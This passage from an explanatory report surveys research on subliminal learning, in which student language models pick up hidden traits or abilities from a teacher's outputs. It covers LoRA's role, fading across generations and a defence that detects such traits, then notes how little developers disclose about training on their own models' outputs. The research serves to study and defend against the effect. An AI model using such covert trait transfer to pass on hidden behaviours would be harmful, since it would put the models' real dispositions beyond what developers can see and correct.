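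*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found it stronger for some traits than others and nearly absent in one model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Tang and colleagues also saw it in full fine-tuning, so LoRA cannot be the whole cause. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) suggests that LoRA strengthens the effect by keeping the student close to its starting point. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that subliminal traits slowly faded over several generations of models.

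Useful abilities can pass between models the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's answers to other questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from about 27% to 60% in the stronger of two setups, while a student from a different base model gained nothing. Excluding all data from related models would lose such gains. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that finds and blocks subliminal traits without harming performance on the task, which may eventually make exclusion less necessary.

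### What developers disclose

Developers rarely say publicly how they treat their own models' outputs. Vu and colleagues compared the descriptions of training data in papers on successive Llama, GPT and Phi models. Meta named the sources for its first Llama model, but described those for the second only as "a new mix of publicly available online data". For Llama 4, it listed public and licensed data and information from its own products and services. Microsoft mentioned text generated by language models in the data for Phi-3, and OpenAI gave no information about the data for GPT-4. None of the quoted descriptions specifies whether the developer removes, labels or discounts text from its own earlier models.

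Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic data from the company's own models but does not name those models. In its account of the goblins, OpenAI does not say whether its records identify the model that wrote each fine-tuning example.
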